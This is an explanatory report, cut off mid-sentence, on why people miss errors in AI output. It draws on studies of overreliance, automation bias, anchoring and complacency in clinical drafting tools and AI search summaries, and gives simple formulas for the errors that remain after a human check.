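# Designing AI tools around the mistakes people make when checking their output

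## What counts as a checking error, and what design can do about it

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft letters, answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Some of the output is wrong, and the companies that offer these systems usually tell users to check it. A checking error is a failure to notice or correct a mistake in AI output. The user may not look at all, may check the wrong thing, or may look at the mistake and miss it. Engineers dealt with similar failures in aviation, nuclear power and hospitals long before chatbots existed. Much of the vocabulary comes from their work, as does the habit of examining a tool's design before blaming its user.

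### Two wrong sentences

Some hospitals use AI tools that draft replies to patients' messages. The doctor can send the draft, edit it or write a new reply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covered 100 clinicians in 14 specialties over 16 weeks. They sent 919 replies and started from the draft in 58% of them. In one exchange, the draft suggested that a patient who had had norovirus wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks and added what could follow if the result came back high.

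Now suppose the draft is worse. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what she can take for knee pain, and the draft reads, "You can take ibuprofen." Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

Several safeguards could stop that sentence from hurting the patient. The model might not have written it if the provider (the company that makes the AI system and offers it under its name) had given the model her medication list. An automatic check could compare every drug in the draft with her record and hold back any that clash. The display could show "warfarin" beside the draft rather than two clicks away. The tool could block sending until the doctor has ticked off each drug against the record. Engineers call this a forcing function, a step that makes the user think or act before accepting an output. The doctor may then spot the clash. After that, a pharmacist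 may ask what else the patient takes, or the patient may read the leaflet in the box.

Patients are a weaker safeguard than they seem. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reprints a draft that ends with a notice that a named person has reviewed and edited the message, which was there before anyone had reviewed it. A patient who reads that notice has good reason not to check the message.

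In the other case, someone asks a search engine for a restaurant, and the AI summary above the links recommends one and lists it as open on Mondays. The hours are real, but they are for a restaurant of the same name in another city. The diner drives over on Monday and finds the restaurant closed. True facts about different businesses have merged into one false answer, a mechanism Forrester (2026) calls entity conflation in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*.

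Here too the model could have avoided confusing the two restaurants, and an automatic check could have compared the hours with the restaurant's own listing. The display could have shown the city next to the hours. The diner could have opened the source or phoned the restaurant. A link beside the sentence would have been weaker evidence than it seems, though. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a study which found that Google's AI summaries regularly contain facts their cited sources do not support. Finally, the restaurant's owner may hear about the mistake from a disappointed customer and ask for a correction, but too late to help that customer.

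In a similar case in July 2026, Google's summary stated that Anna Mae's, a restaurant and bakery in Millbank, Ontario, would close for good at the end of the month. According to CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery 'panicked'* (2026), the system had mistaken it for a bakery of the same name in Illinois. MediaPost's *Bakery Owner Panicked After AI Overview Hung A Closing Sign* (2026) reports that the summary appeared when people searched for the bakery by name. A searcher who believed the summary lost only a meal out, but the owner risked losing her customers even though she wasn't the one reading it.

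*It is time to talk about people* applies the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of such chains to health care. Each barrier against failure has weak spots, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and harm gets through when the holes line up. The doctor is one barrier, and the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital) each control several others.

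### The vocabulary

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish this behavior from trust, which is a state of mind, and point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A doctor can distrust the tool and still send the ibuprofen draft because forty more messages are waiting.

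Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject or redo output that is right. A doctor who deletes a sound draft and types the same advice from scratch harms nobody, but loses the time the tool was supposed to save. Under-reliance is not a checking error, but it matters here because a design that makes people more suspicious of wrong output can easily make them more suspicious of right output too.

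Automation bias, one of several causes of overreliance, is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. A doctor shows it when they remember the warfarin but see the confidently worded draft and conclude that the system must have taken it into account. Never reading the draft is a failure to check rather than automation bias.

Checking errors also differ in what the user misses. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong output, as when the doctor sends the ibuprofen sentence. In an error of omission, the user doesn't notice that the output left something out. Suppose the patient had also mentioned, in her last line, that her stools had turned black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. A draft that answered her knee question perfectly but ignored the stools would contain no false sentence for the doctor to catch. Real drafts fail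 in both ways. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a test on eye patients' questions in which the unsuitable answers contained inappropriate recommendations and incorrect or missing information. Omissions are probably harder for a reader to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write up medical consultations, explains that the clinician has to recognise what is absent, with nothing on the page to correct.

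Some quantities turn these words into something a designer can measure. The checking rate, *c*, is the share of outputs that users examine at all. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of faulty outputs that they catch when they do examine them. Residual error, *r*, is the share of outputs still wrong after the human check. If *e* is the share that was wrong to begin with, then

r = e × (1 − c × d)

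This holds if users examine faulty and sound outputs equally often, fix what they catch and add no mistakes of their own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and doctors examine 80% of all drafts and detect 60% of the wrong ones they examine. They catch 24 wrong drafts and send the other 26, so more than half get through even though doctors examined most of the drafts. Residual error is 2.6%.

Hospitals can't get these rates from their usage logs. Clinicians in the 16-week study ignored the draft 42% of the time, but that figure alone can't distinguish under-reliance from sound judgement about bad drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit before sending. Those edits don't show that clinicians caught the errors, because a doctor can make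 the greeting warmer and still leave the ibuprofen in. To measure detection, someone has to know independently which drafts were wrong.

### Why engineers say "use error"

Safety engineers deliberately say "use error" instead of "user error". A use error is an act or omission by a user that leads to a result the maker did not intend, and the term implies no blame. Lowry, Quinn and colleagues (2012) give the reason in *Technical Evaluation, Testing, and Validation of the Usability of Electronic Health Records*: people do make mistakes, but many errors come from flawed designs, such as badly written messages or missing information. The British medical device regulator's *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (MHRA, 2021) adds that a use error can result from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings. Changing the interface,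 task or surroundings may prevent the error even when the user stays the same.

These definitions were developed for devices such as infusion pumps and auto-injectors, and they need some care when applied to AI output. The MHRA's guidance excludes malfunctions from use error, but the ibuprofen reply is both, since the model produced a false sentence and the doctor let it through. The US FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) fits better. It defines a use error as one that device failure did not *solely* cause, and it recognises hazards that arise from use and device failure together. Checking errors belong in that overlap, so the model's mistake and a bad checking screen both count as faults, even though the doctor has a duty to read the reply.

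A user who sees the notice "AI can make mistakes, check the answer" and carries on without checking may still be making a use error. The international standard, IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), counts use errors as part of normal use, which the manufacturer has to plan for. It separates them from "abnormal use", which covers sabotage, recklessness and the deliberate disregard of safety information, but only when the act is also beyond any further reasonable means of controlling the risk through the interface. The FDA adopted this condition in nearly the same words when it revised its guidance in August 2026, as the consultancy Research Collective reports. A skipped check therefore remains a use error, which the maker has to deal with, as long as a better display or a forcing function is reasonably available. Adding a disclaimer does not remove that responsibility. The MHRA's guidance treats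 accompanying documents as part of the user interface, so the notice is one more component that may or may not work.

The change of wording has not ended the habit of blame. Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, describes a doctor who enters a medication order twice because the software and the workflow allow it. Depending on the reporting scheme, staff might file the event as a medication error, a user's entry mistake, a workflow issue or a software problem. Jabin argues that "use error" can itself become a category that blames one person for a complex event. The warning is fair, though it rests on argument rather than measurement. The term helps only if whoever files the report also asks what made the error likely.

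### What a designer can assume about the user

Anyone who builds a drafting tool or a search summary has to assume something about how people will check its output, and that assumption shapes the product.

The designer can assume a careful user, who examines every output and catches every mistake. In the formula, *c* and *d* then both equal 1, and residual error is zero however bad the model is, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. It is popular because the provider only has to add a disclaimer and can leave the checking to the user. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, note that calls for human oversight make users "the last line of defense against AI failures", while overreliance makes that role hard to fill. The assumption also ignores checking cost, which is the time, effort and money needed to find out whether an output is right. *For the record* cites simulations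 in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted consultation note.

The designer can instead assume that users will behave as they do in studies, skipping some checks and missing some mistakes, at rates that researchers have measured for many tasks. Medical device makers are supposed to work this way. According to the FDA's guidance, many use errors can't be anticipated until somebody simulates the use of the device and watches. Lowry and colleagues therefore want representative users to perform realistic tasks before a health-record system goes live, while testers count the errors and how many of them the users corrected. For the drafting tool, testers would plant wrong drafts in a test inbox and see how many doctors send them. Such testing costs money, and the results go out of date. Last year's model perhaps made cruder mistakes, so a detection rate measured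 with it may be too high for this year's.

Alternatively, the designer can assume that no one checks the output. Then *c* is zero, residual error equals the model's error rate, and the rest of the system has to make that rate tolerable. A drafting tool built this way might never name a drug, or might pass every drug name through an interaction check before the doctor sees the draft. A restaurant summary might show opening hours only when they match the restaurant's own listing. This assumption makes tools less useful, because doctors do catch mistakes, and a tool designed as if they never did will withhold drafts that they could have corrected in seconds.

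### What makes a setting safety-critical

The reasonable assumption depends on the consequences of an uncaught error. A setting is safety-critical if an uncaught error can cause death, injury or comparable irreversible harm. It is low-stakes if a typical uncaught error does little harm and the people affected can undo it.

Severity matters most in judging a checking error. In its guidance, the FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. It gives severity more weight than probability because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine. The 2026 revision kept the focus on critical tasks, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). Reversibility matters almost as much, since the diner can eat somewhere else but a haemorrhage can't be undone.

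Errors also differ in who bears the loss, and a loss that looks trivial to the user can be serious for someone else. A diner who trusts the wrong opening hours bears the loss herself, which gives her some reason to check next time. A doctor checks on behalf of a patient, who is the one harmed if the doctor misses an error. People searching for Anna Mae's had almost no reason to check, while the owner had every reason to but had no part in their searches. CBC describes her doing everything she could to let people know that she was still open.

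One definition looks at what an error *can* do and the other at what it *typically* does, so a single tool can meet both. Most mistakes in a restaurant summary do little harm, but a false statement that a dish contains no peanuts could kill someone. A doctor's draft may contain nothing riskier than the wrong day for an appointment. It therefore makes more sense to classify sentences and tasks than whole products, and where both definitions fit, the FDA's reasoning favours going by the worst case.

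It is still unclear how far designers should build around checking errors. Every safeguard takes money or time or reduces useful output, and safety engineers would turn to warnings only after better measures. People other than designers also face the question of how much checking anyone can ask of users, who did not write the mistakes in the output and often have no way to recognise them.

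## The mistakes people make when they check AI output

People miss mistakes in AI output for different reasons, and a change to the tool that helps with one may not help with another. For example, a diner who reads an AI summary of a restaurant and never opens the restaurant's own page needs different help from one who opens the page already convinced that the summary is right.

### Not checking at all

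Some people don't check AI output even when a check takes one click. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. People could click a button to search Google for the question or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Sixty-three people never opened a web page other than an AI tool, while 82 opened at least one such page for every question.

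Whether people checked an answer depended on the person and hardly at all on the question. They checked wrong answers about as often as right ones, with no measurable difference, and would have caught more errors by aiming the same number of checks at the doubtful answers. People did search somewhat more when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, but this hunch was unreliable and led them to reject right answers along with wrong ones. Afterwards, 115 people said they checked in some circumstances and not in others, but according to the browser logs, 145 had opened web pages either for every question or for none.

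People who trusted chatbots more searched less. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency at a Romanian hospital, where 56 of the staff surveyed used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly to write clinical documents. These users reported checking 70% of outputs line by line on average, and the more they trusted the tools' accuracy, the less they reported checking. People tend to overstate how diligent they are, so the true rate is probably lower. Nearly two thirds of these users had already come across an error that could have affected a patient's care, so finding such an error evidently does not make people check everything.

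*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify independently.

### Judging by polish

When a colleague hands over a well-formatted report, the formatting is weak evidence that someone also took care over the numbers. It isn't evidence of care in a language model's output, because models produce clean prose and tidy tables whether or not the content is right. Readers who still treat polished formatting as a sign of care will check the most polished output less carefully than the rest.

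Figures from Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) fit this account. The index analysed 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude during one week in January 2026. In about an eighth of them, Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users put more into their instructions in those conversations than in the others, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning.

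These are correlations, and Anthropic offers other explanations. People who ask for a page layout may have few facts to check, and people who ask for a program may test it by running it outside the conversation, where Anthropic can't see. For code, the second explanation seems at least as good as the idea that people check less when the output looks polished.

Yazan and colleagues have better evidence on a related matter, the chatbot's tone, because they assigned it at random. Half of their participants saw neutral answers, and the other half saw the same answers rewritten with an enthusiastic greeting, emojis and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. The warm tone did not change how often people looked elsewhere, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Only seven people mentioned the tone when asked how they had decided what to trust,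 and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth decides which source people pick when sources conflict. That may be true, but the finding needs repeating. It came from one of many statistical tests and passed the usual threshold only modestly (p = 0.03), and warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right. Both results can be true, because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong answers.

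### Missing what isn't there

A doctor checking a draft reply naturally reads it sentence by sentence and asks whether each one is true, which can't reveal what the draft leaves out. To find an omission, the doctor has to go back to the patient's message, work out what a good reply must contain and compare the draft with that list. By then they have done most of the work of writing the reply.

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area handle 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They planted errors in four of the drafts, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent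 signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with the textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits, so at least four others edited it but left the error in.

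Only five of the 20 doctors noticed the most dangerous error in the set, which was that the draft had overlooked the child's ketoacidosis. But the experiment doesn't show that omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the doctors did badly on both, and with 20 people a difference of two or three means little.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast X-ray cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The readers seem to have taken the missing mark as reassurance, and so overlooked cancers that they could find unaided. The experiment was small, and its designers deliberately included many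 AI errors.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Once they see a proposed answer, they look for errors in it instead of working out their own, and they are easily convinced that it has none.

The best-known medical demonstration predates the spread of language models in hospitals. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram and told the radiologists that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected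 very experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the same question with chatbots and a much larger group, running three experiments with 1,372 people in total. The experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that immediately comes to mind. In the test's most famous item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting price for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct price is 5 cents. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o for each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification.

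The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom had no AI assistant. The others consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles where they never opened the chat. People with AI were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not clearly drop as the number of wrong answers went up.

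The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant misled people, because people without AI got more than half of these puzzles wrong anyway, many of them presumably by falling for the same tempting answer. The fall in accuracy is a fairer measure, and it was 14 points across all the faulty trials. If the assistant made no difference to people who left the chat closed, the fall was about 27 points on the trials where people opened it, which is still very large.

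Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every wrong answer that a user followed as a surrender, though some users may have thought hard and made the same mistake themselves. The data therefore can't fully support the term as a description of how people were thinking, but they do show that people's accuracy rose and fell with the AI's.

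Time pressure had little effect on how often people followed wrong AI answers. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people followed 72.3% of wrong AI answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. The limit mostly hurt people who rejected the wrong answer, because they then had no time to find the right one.

In the third experiment, people were offered 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. Rejection of wrong AI answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because the experiment introduced pay and feedback together, it can't show which caused the improvement. Even with money at stake and feedback that let them see the assistant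 failing about half the time, people still accepted most of its wrong answers when they consulted it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered critical evaluation of its output. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but the planted errors still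 lowered the doctors' scores.

Human advice can have the same effect. In another experiment Sánchez describes, doctors received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses about equally. People can also anchor on their own first idea. Sánchez reports a trial that randomly divided 50 doctors into two groups. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors had dismissed correct advice from GPT-4 when it contradicted their first impression. They did not test this, but if they were right, anchoring leads doctors to rely too much on AI when they see its answer first and too little when they have already made up their minds.

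Searching for evidence doesn't necessarily stop people from anchoring on the chatbot's answer. In the warm-chatbot experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than those who opened fewer. Yazan and colleagues think that participants had the chatbot's answer in mind and stopped at the first page that matched it. Another possible explanation is that the researchers used the most common misleading answers in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answers, so even an unbiased search was quite likely to turn up the same mistake.

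### Asking the same AI to confirm itself

People also check an answer by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. In the warm-chatbot experiment, the users who trusted chatbots most did this. They sent more follow-up questions and opened fewer outside sources.

A second opinion is useful only if it can be wrong for different reasons from the first. Suppose two independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time. Both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, so their agreement is strong evidence. But a second answer from the same model will tend to be wrong whenever the first one is, because it may rely on the same learned misconception or the same misleading page. In the extreme case, the two answers always agree and are both wrong 5% of the time, so the second answer makes the user more confident but no more likely to be right.

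Asking the model to show its working has a similar weakness. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was misleading, their second attempt often showed no improvement or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not correct this. The estimates are extremely imprecise, but the result makes sense, because a model's explanation of its own wrong answer will usually support that answer.

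In the warm-chatbot experiment, people who sent the chatbot more messages were slightly more accurate overall, but the link was too weak to be sure of when the researchers looked only at wrong answers. The link may exist because the researchers had generated answers repeatedly until they got a wrong one, so asking again could produce the right one. Asking again may catch occasional errors like these, but it won't catch an error that the model makes every time.

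People who also consulted other AI tools did better still, and Yazan and colleagues recommend the practice. But each person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. So consulting other tools looks more like a habit of careful users than a technique that would make anyone more accurate.

### Relaxing as the tool proves reliable

When a tool is usually right, its users learn to stop checking its output. Engineers call this complacency. Biro and colleagues thought the doctors in their study may have become less vigilant because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error.

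A related problem occurs in visual search, the task of finding a target among other objects, as when an airport screener looks for a knife in X-rayed luggage. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This happens partly because searchers who seldom find anything learn to give up sooner on each image. They also come to require more evidence before they report a target, since "nothing there" has nearly always been the right answer. Even diligent searchers can develop these habits, because both are reasonable responses to experience.

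Reading a paragraph is different from scanning a picture, so it's unclear how strongly the effect carries over to AI text, though it would be surprising if it didn't carry over at all. People seem to do well when mistakes are very common. *For the record* cites speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But garbled dictation is often easy to spot for other reasons, so the difference between these results and those for rare mistakes can't be due to frequency alone.

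People sensibly rely less on an AI tool when they see it fail more often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

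Those participants saw every failure, but ordinary users see only the ones they notice. A doctor who misses an error in a draft will usually remember the draft as fine. As the doctor checks less, the tool appears to improve, which gives the doctor a reason to check even less.

People may therefore check a better AI less carefully, so a small improvement in the model can leave users with more errors than before. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 drafts were wrong and 26 of those got through. Suppose a slightly better model makes only 40 mistakes, but doctors now examine 60% of drafts instead of 80% and detect half of the errors in them instead of 60%. They catch 12 errors and miss 28. A large improvement avoids this problem because if the model makes only ten mistakes, at most ten can get through, even if doctors check nothing. The risk is greatest when a tool is accurate enough that people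 check it less carefully but still makes mistakes often enough to matter.

### Losing the skill to check

How well people check AI output depends on their own skill, and leaving the work to a machine may erode that skill. The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed *without* AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection system. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the system was introduced and 22.4% after.

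Sánchez, whose review found no other direct study of this kind, treats it as only an early signal. The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop. Three months also seems very short for experienced specialists to forget what an adenoma looks like. It seems more likely that they had got used to waiting for the machine to mark adenomas, a habit that might disappear as quickly as it formed.

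In a randomised trial of such a system, doctors using AI found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it, so patients may well be better off while the system works. The harm comes when it fails or misses something, because the doctor who is supposed to catch the problem has become worse at doing so. To study this effect in people who check AI-written text, researchers would need to test them without the tool before and after months of using it, and few employers have a reason to run such a study. The worry is greater for beginners, who might never acquire the skill that the 19 Polish doctors already had.

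### How far laboratory results carry over

Most of these experiments used far more errors than a real tool would produce. About half of the AI's answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's study and in the warm-chatbot experiment, as were half of the recommendations given to the misled doctors in Pakistan. The proportion was 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment and 22% for the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study. Yazan and colleagues planned to take all their questions from a public collection that language models had answered badly, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

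High error rates in laboratory studies exaggerate the total harm, since a user who follows 80% of wrong answers suffers little if wrong answers are very rare. But they may well understate the chance that a user misses any particular error, because people who often see errors have more reason to stay alert. Designers should therefore not use laboratory error rates, and should treat laboratory detection rates as possibly too high.

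Breast screening illustrates the first distortion. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and no more cancers surfaced between screening rounds than with standard reading. Someone who had read only the mammography experiment might have expected much worse results, but the two findings are compatible. Radiologists can be bad at resisting wrong suggestions and still do better overall with a system that makes few of them.

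Another difficulty with planted errors is that researchers choose them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) avoided this by letting the AI make its own mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran without showing the doctor anything, so the researchers could tell how often doctors would reach the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

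Doctors who could not see the AI's diagnosis still gave the same one in 38.8% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Among doctors who could see it, this rose to 55.8%. Overreliance might explain only the 17-point difference, and with so few doctors even that could be chance. An experiment that counted only agreement with the AI would have reported 55.8% and made the problem look about three times as large. Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. However, one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and neither group of doctors could use reference works, which makes any help look better. Other researchers should still copy the comparison with doctors who could not see the AI's diagnosis.

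The medical studies all used small samples, of 10 screening readers, 13 family doctors, 20 primary care doctors, 27 radiologists and 44 trained doctors. Samples of this size can show that an effect exists, but they can't establish how large it is. Shaw and Nave had a large sample, but their puzzles measure one narrow sort of reasoning, and participants could check an answer only by solving the puzzle again, whereas a doctor who doubts a draft can open the patient's record.

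A long series of tasks may create the complacency it is supposed to measure. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study went through 18 drafts, most of them fine, for fictional patients. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up their readers' trust before testing it. This is a serious objection to applying the findings to someone who asks a search engine about a restaurant once a week. It is weaker for doctors and radiologists, whose real inboxes and screening lists are also long series in which most items are fine.

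People appear more careful with AI output in working hospitals than in the laboratory. In the 16-week study of AI drafts, clinicians kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording in only 227 of their 919 replies, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. The AI's text contributed little or nothing to the other three quarters. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that few clinicians in live pilots used the drafts. A doctor who rewrites nearly everything has few AI sentences left to misjudge, but may still miss something the draft left out. These drafts date from 2025 or earlier. As drafts improve, doctors will presumably keep more of them, and laboratory results will become a better guide to what happens in hospitals.

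### Predictable groups, unpredictable people

Designers can predict some of these mistakes for almost any group of users. Wrong advice makes people less accurate than they would have been alone. This happened with online volunteers and with radiologists at every level of experience, and neither a time limit nor cash rewards removed the effect. Designers of drafting tools can also expect a good share of readers, whoever they are, to miss something important that a fluent draft leaves out.

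Whether a given person checks at all is much harder to predict. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of 485 people opened the chat at most once, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether the AI was right or wrong. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, found similar variation among 141 users of AI note-takers, with 41% saying they corrected nearly all the notes and 16% saying they corrected a tenth or fewer. Some of that variation may come from differences in the tools or in what the doctors thought needed correcting.

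People with certain traits tend to catch more errors once they are looking for them. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoy effortful thinking, were better at resisting wrong answers. Junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong output more often, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In the warm-chatbot experiment, people who knew more about how chatbots work did better when the chatbot was wrong, but they were no more likely to look anything up. This suggests that knowledge helps people detect errors without making them check more often.

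Trust predicted overreliance more consistently than anything else, but it is less useful than it appears because Shaw and Nave, like Yazan and colleagues, measured it after the task. By then, people who had caught the AI in a mistake had reason to report less trust. Differences in checking may therefore have caused some of the differences in trust, rather than the reverse.

These differences between people also make averages misleading. A checking rate of 70% could mean that every doctor reads seven drafts in ten, or that seven of ten doctors read all their drafts and three read none. The hospital might miss the same number of errors in both cases, but in the second, all the unread drafts go to the patients of three doctors.

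## What a human check catches, and when it is worth making

A human check catches only some errors. Whether it is worth making depends on how many errors it removes, how much harm they would have done and how long the check takes. Simple arithmetic is enough to decide some cases, even though researchers have measured several of these quantities badly or not at all.

### How many errors get through

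In the formula for residual error, r = e × (1 − c × d), the checking rate and the detection rate matter only through their product. Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time, and its users check half of its outputs and catch 60% of the errors in them. Then c × d is 0.30, and 1.4% of outputs are still wrong after the check. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples are illustrative.) If the provider then cuts the error rate to 1.5% but users relax until c × d falls to 0.05, 1.425% of outputs stay wrong, slightly more than before.

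Users also add mistakes of their own. A doctor may "correct" a sound dose to a wrong one, or delete a warning that the patient needed. If *w* is the share of right outputs that users spoil when they examine them, the formula becomes

r = e × (1 − c × d) + (1 − e) × c × w

Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one in the first example, so even a small *w* can raise the error rate considerably. If users spoil 1% of the right outputs they examine, residual error rises from 1.4% to 1.89%, which removes most of the benefit of checking. If they spoil more than about 1.2%, the error rate is higher than it would be without checking.

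Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, do the same accounting for yes-or-no decisions. A person improves on the AI only if their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones. In one of their examples, the AI gets seven out of ten decisions right. Someone who overrides all ten catches all three mistakes, which would earn a perfect score in an experiment that measured only detection, but ends up with only three right answers.

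### Why a second check may add little

Two human readers can miss the same errors, much as a chatbot can miss its own mistake when it checks its answer. Suppose each reader catches 60% of the errors. If they fail independently, 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. Some errors, however, are harder to see than others. If each reader catches 90% of the obvious half and 30% of the subtle half, each still catches 60% overall, but 25% get past both.

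*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this problem for AI systems that check each other. In one setting, nine AI workers vote on an answer. Each is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases, but in 10% of cases something misleads them all and each is wrong 90% of the time. The majority is then wrong in about 11.8% of all cases. A verifier that errs 2% of the time in both kinds of case lowers this to 2%. A verifier that is equally good in ordinary cases but always wrong in the misleading ones errs in 11.8% of all cases, so using it does not reduce the error rate.

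In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund. Their output included citations and confidence levels. Adding a step in which the tools checked their own output against the source almost doubled the running time, but average accuracy stayed at 94.8%.

Having many readers doesn't solve the problem either. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models scholars who read AI summaries and points out that everyone who uses the same summary sees the same error.

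### When a check pays

A check costs *k*, in money or in time converted to money. It prevents a loss *L* only if the output is wrong and the user notices. On average it therefore pays if

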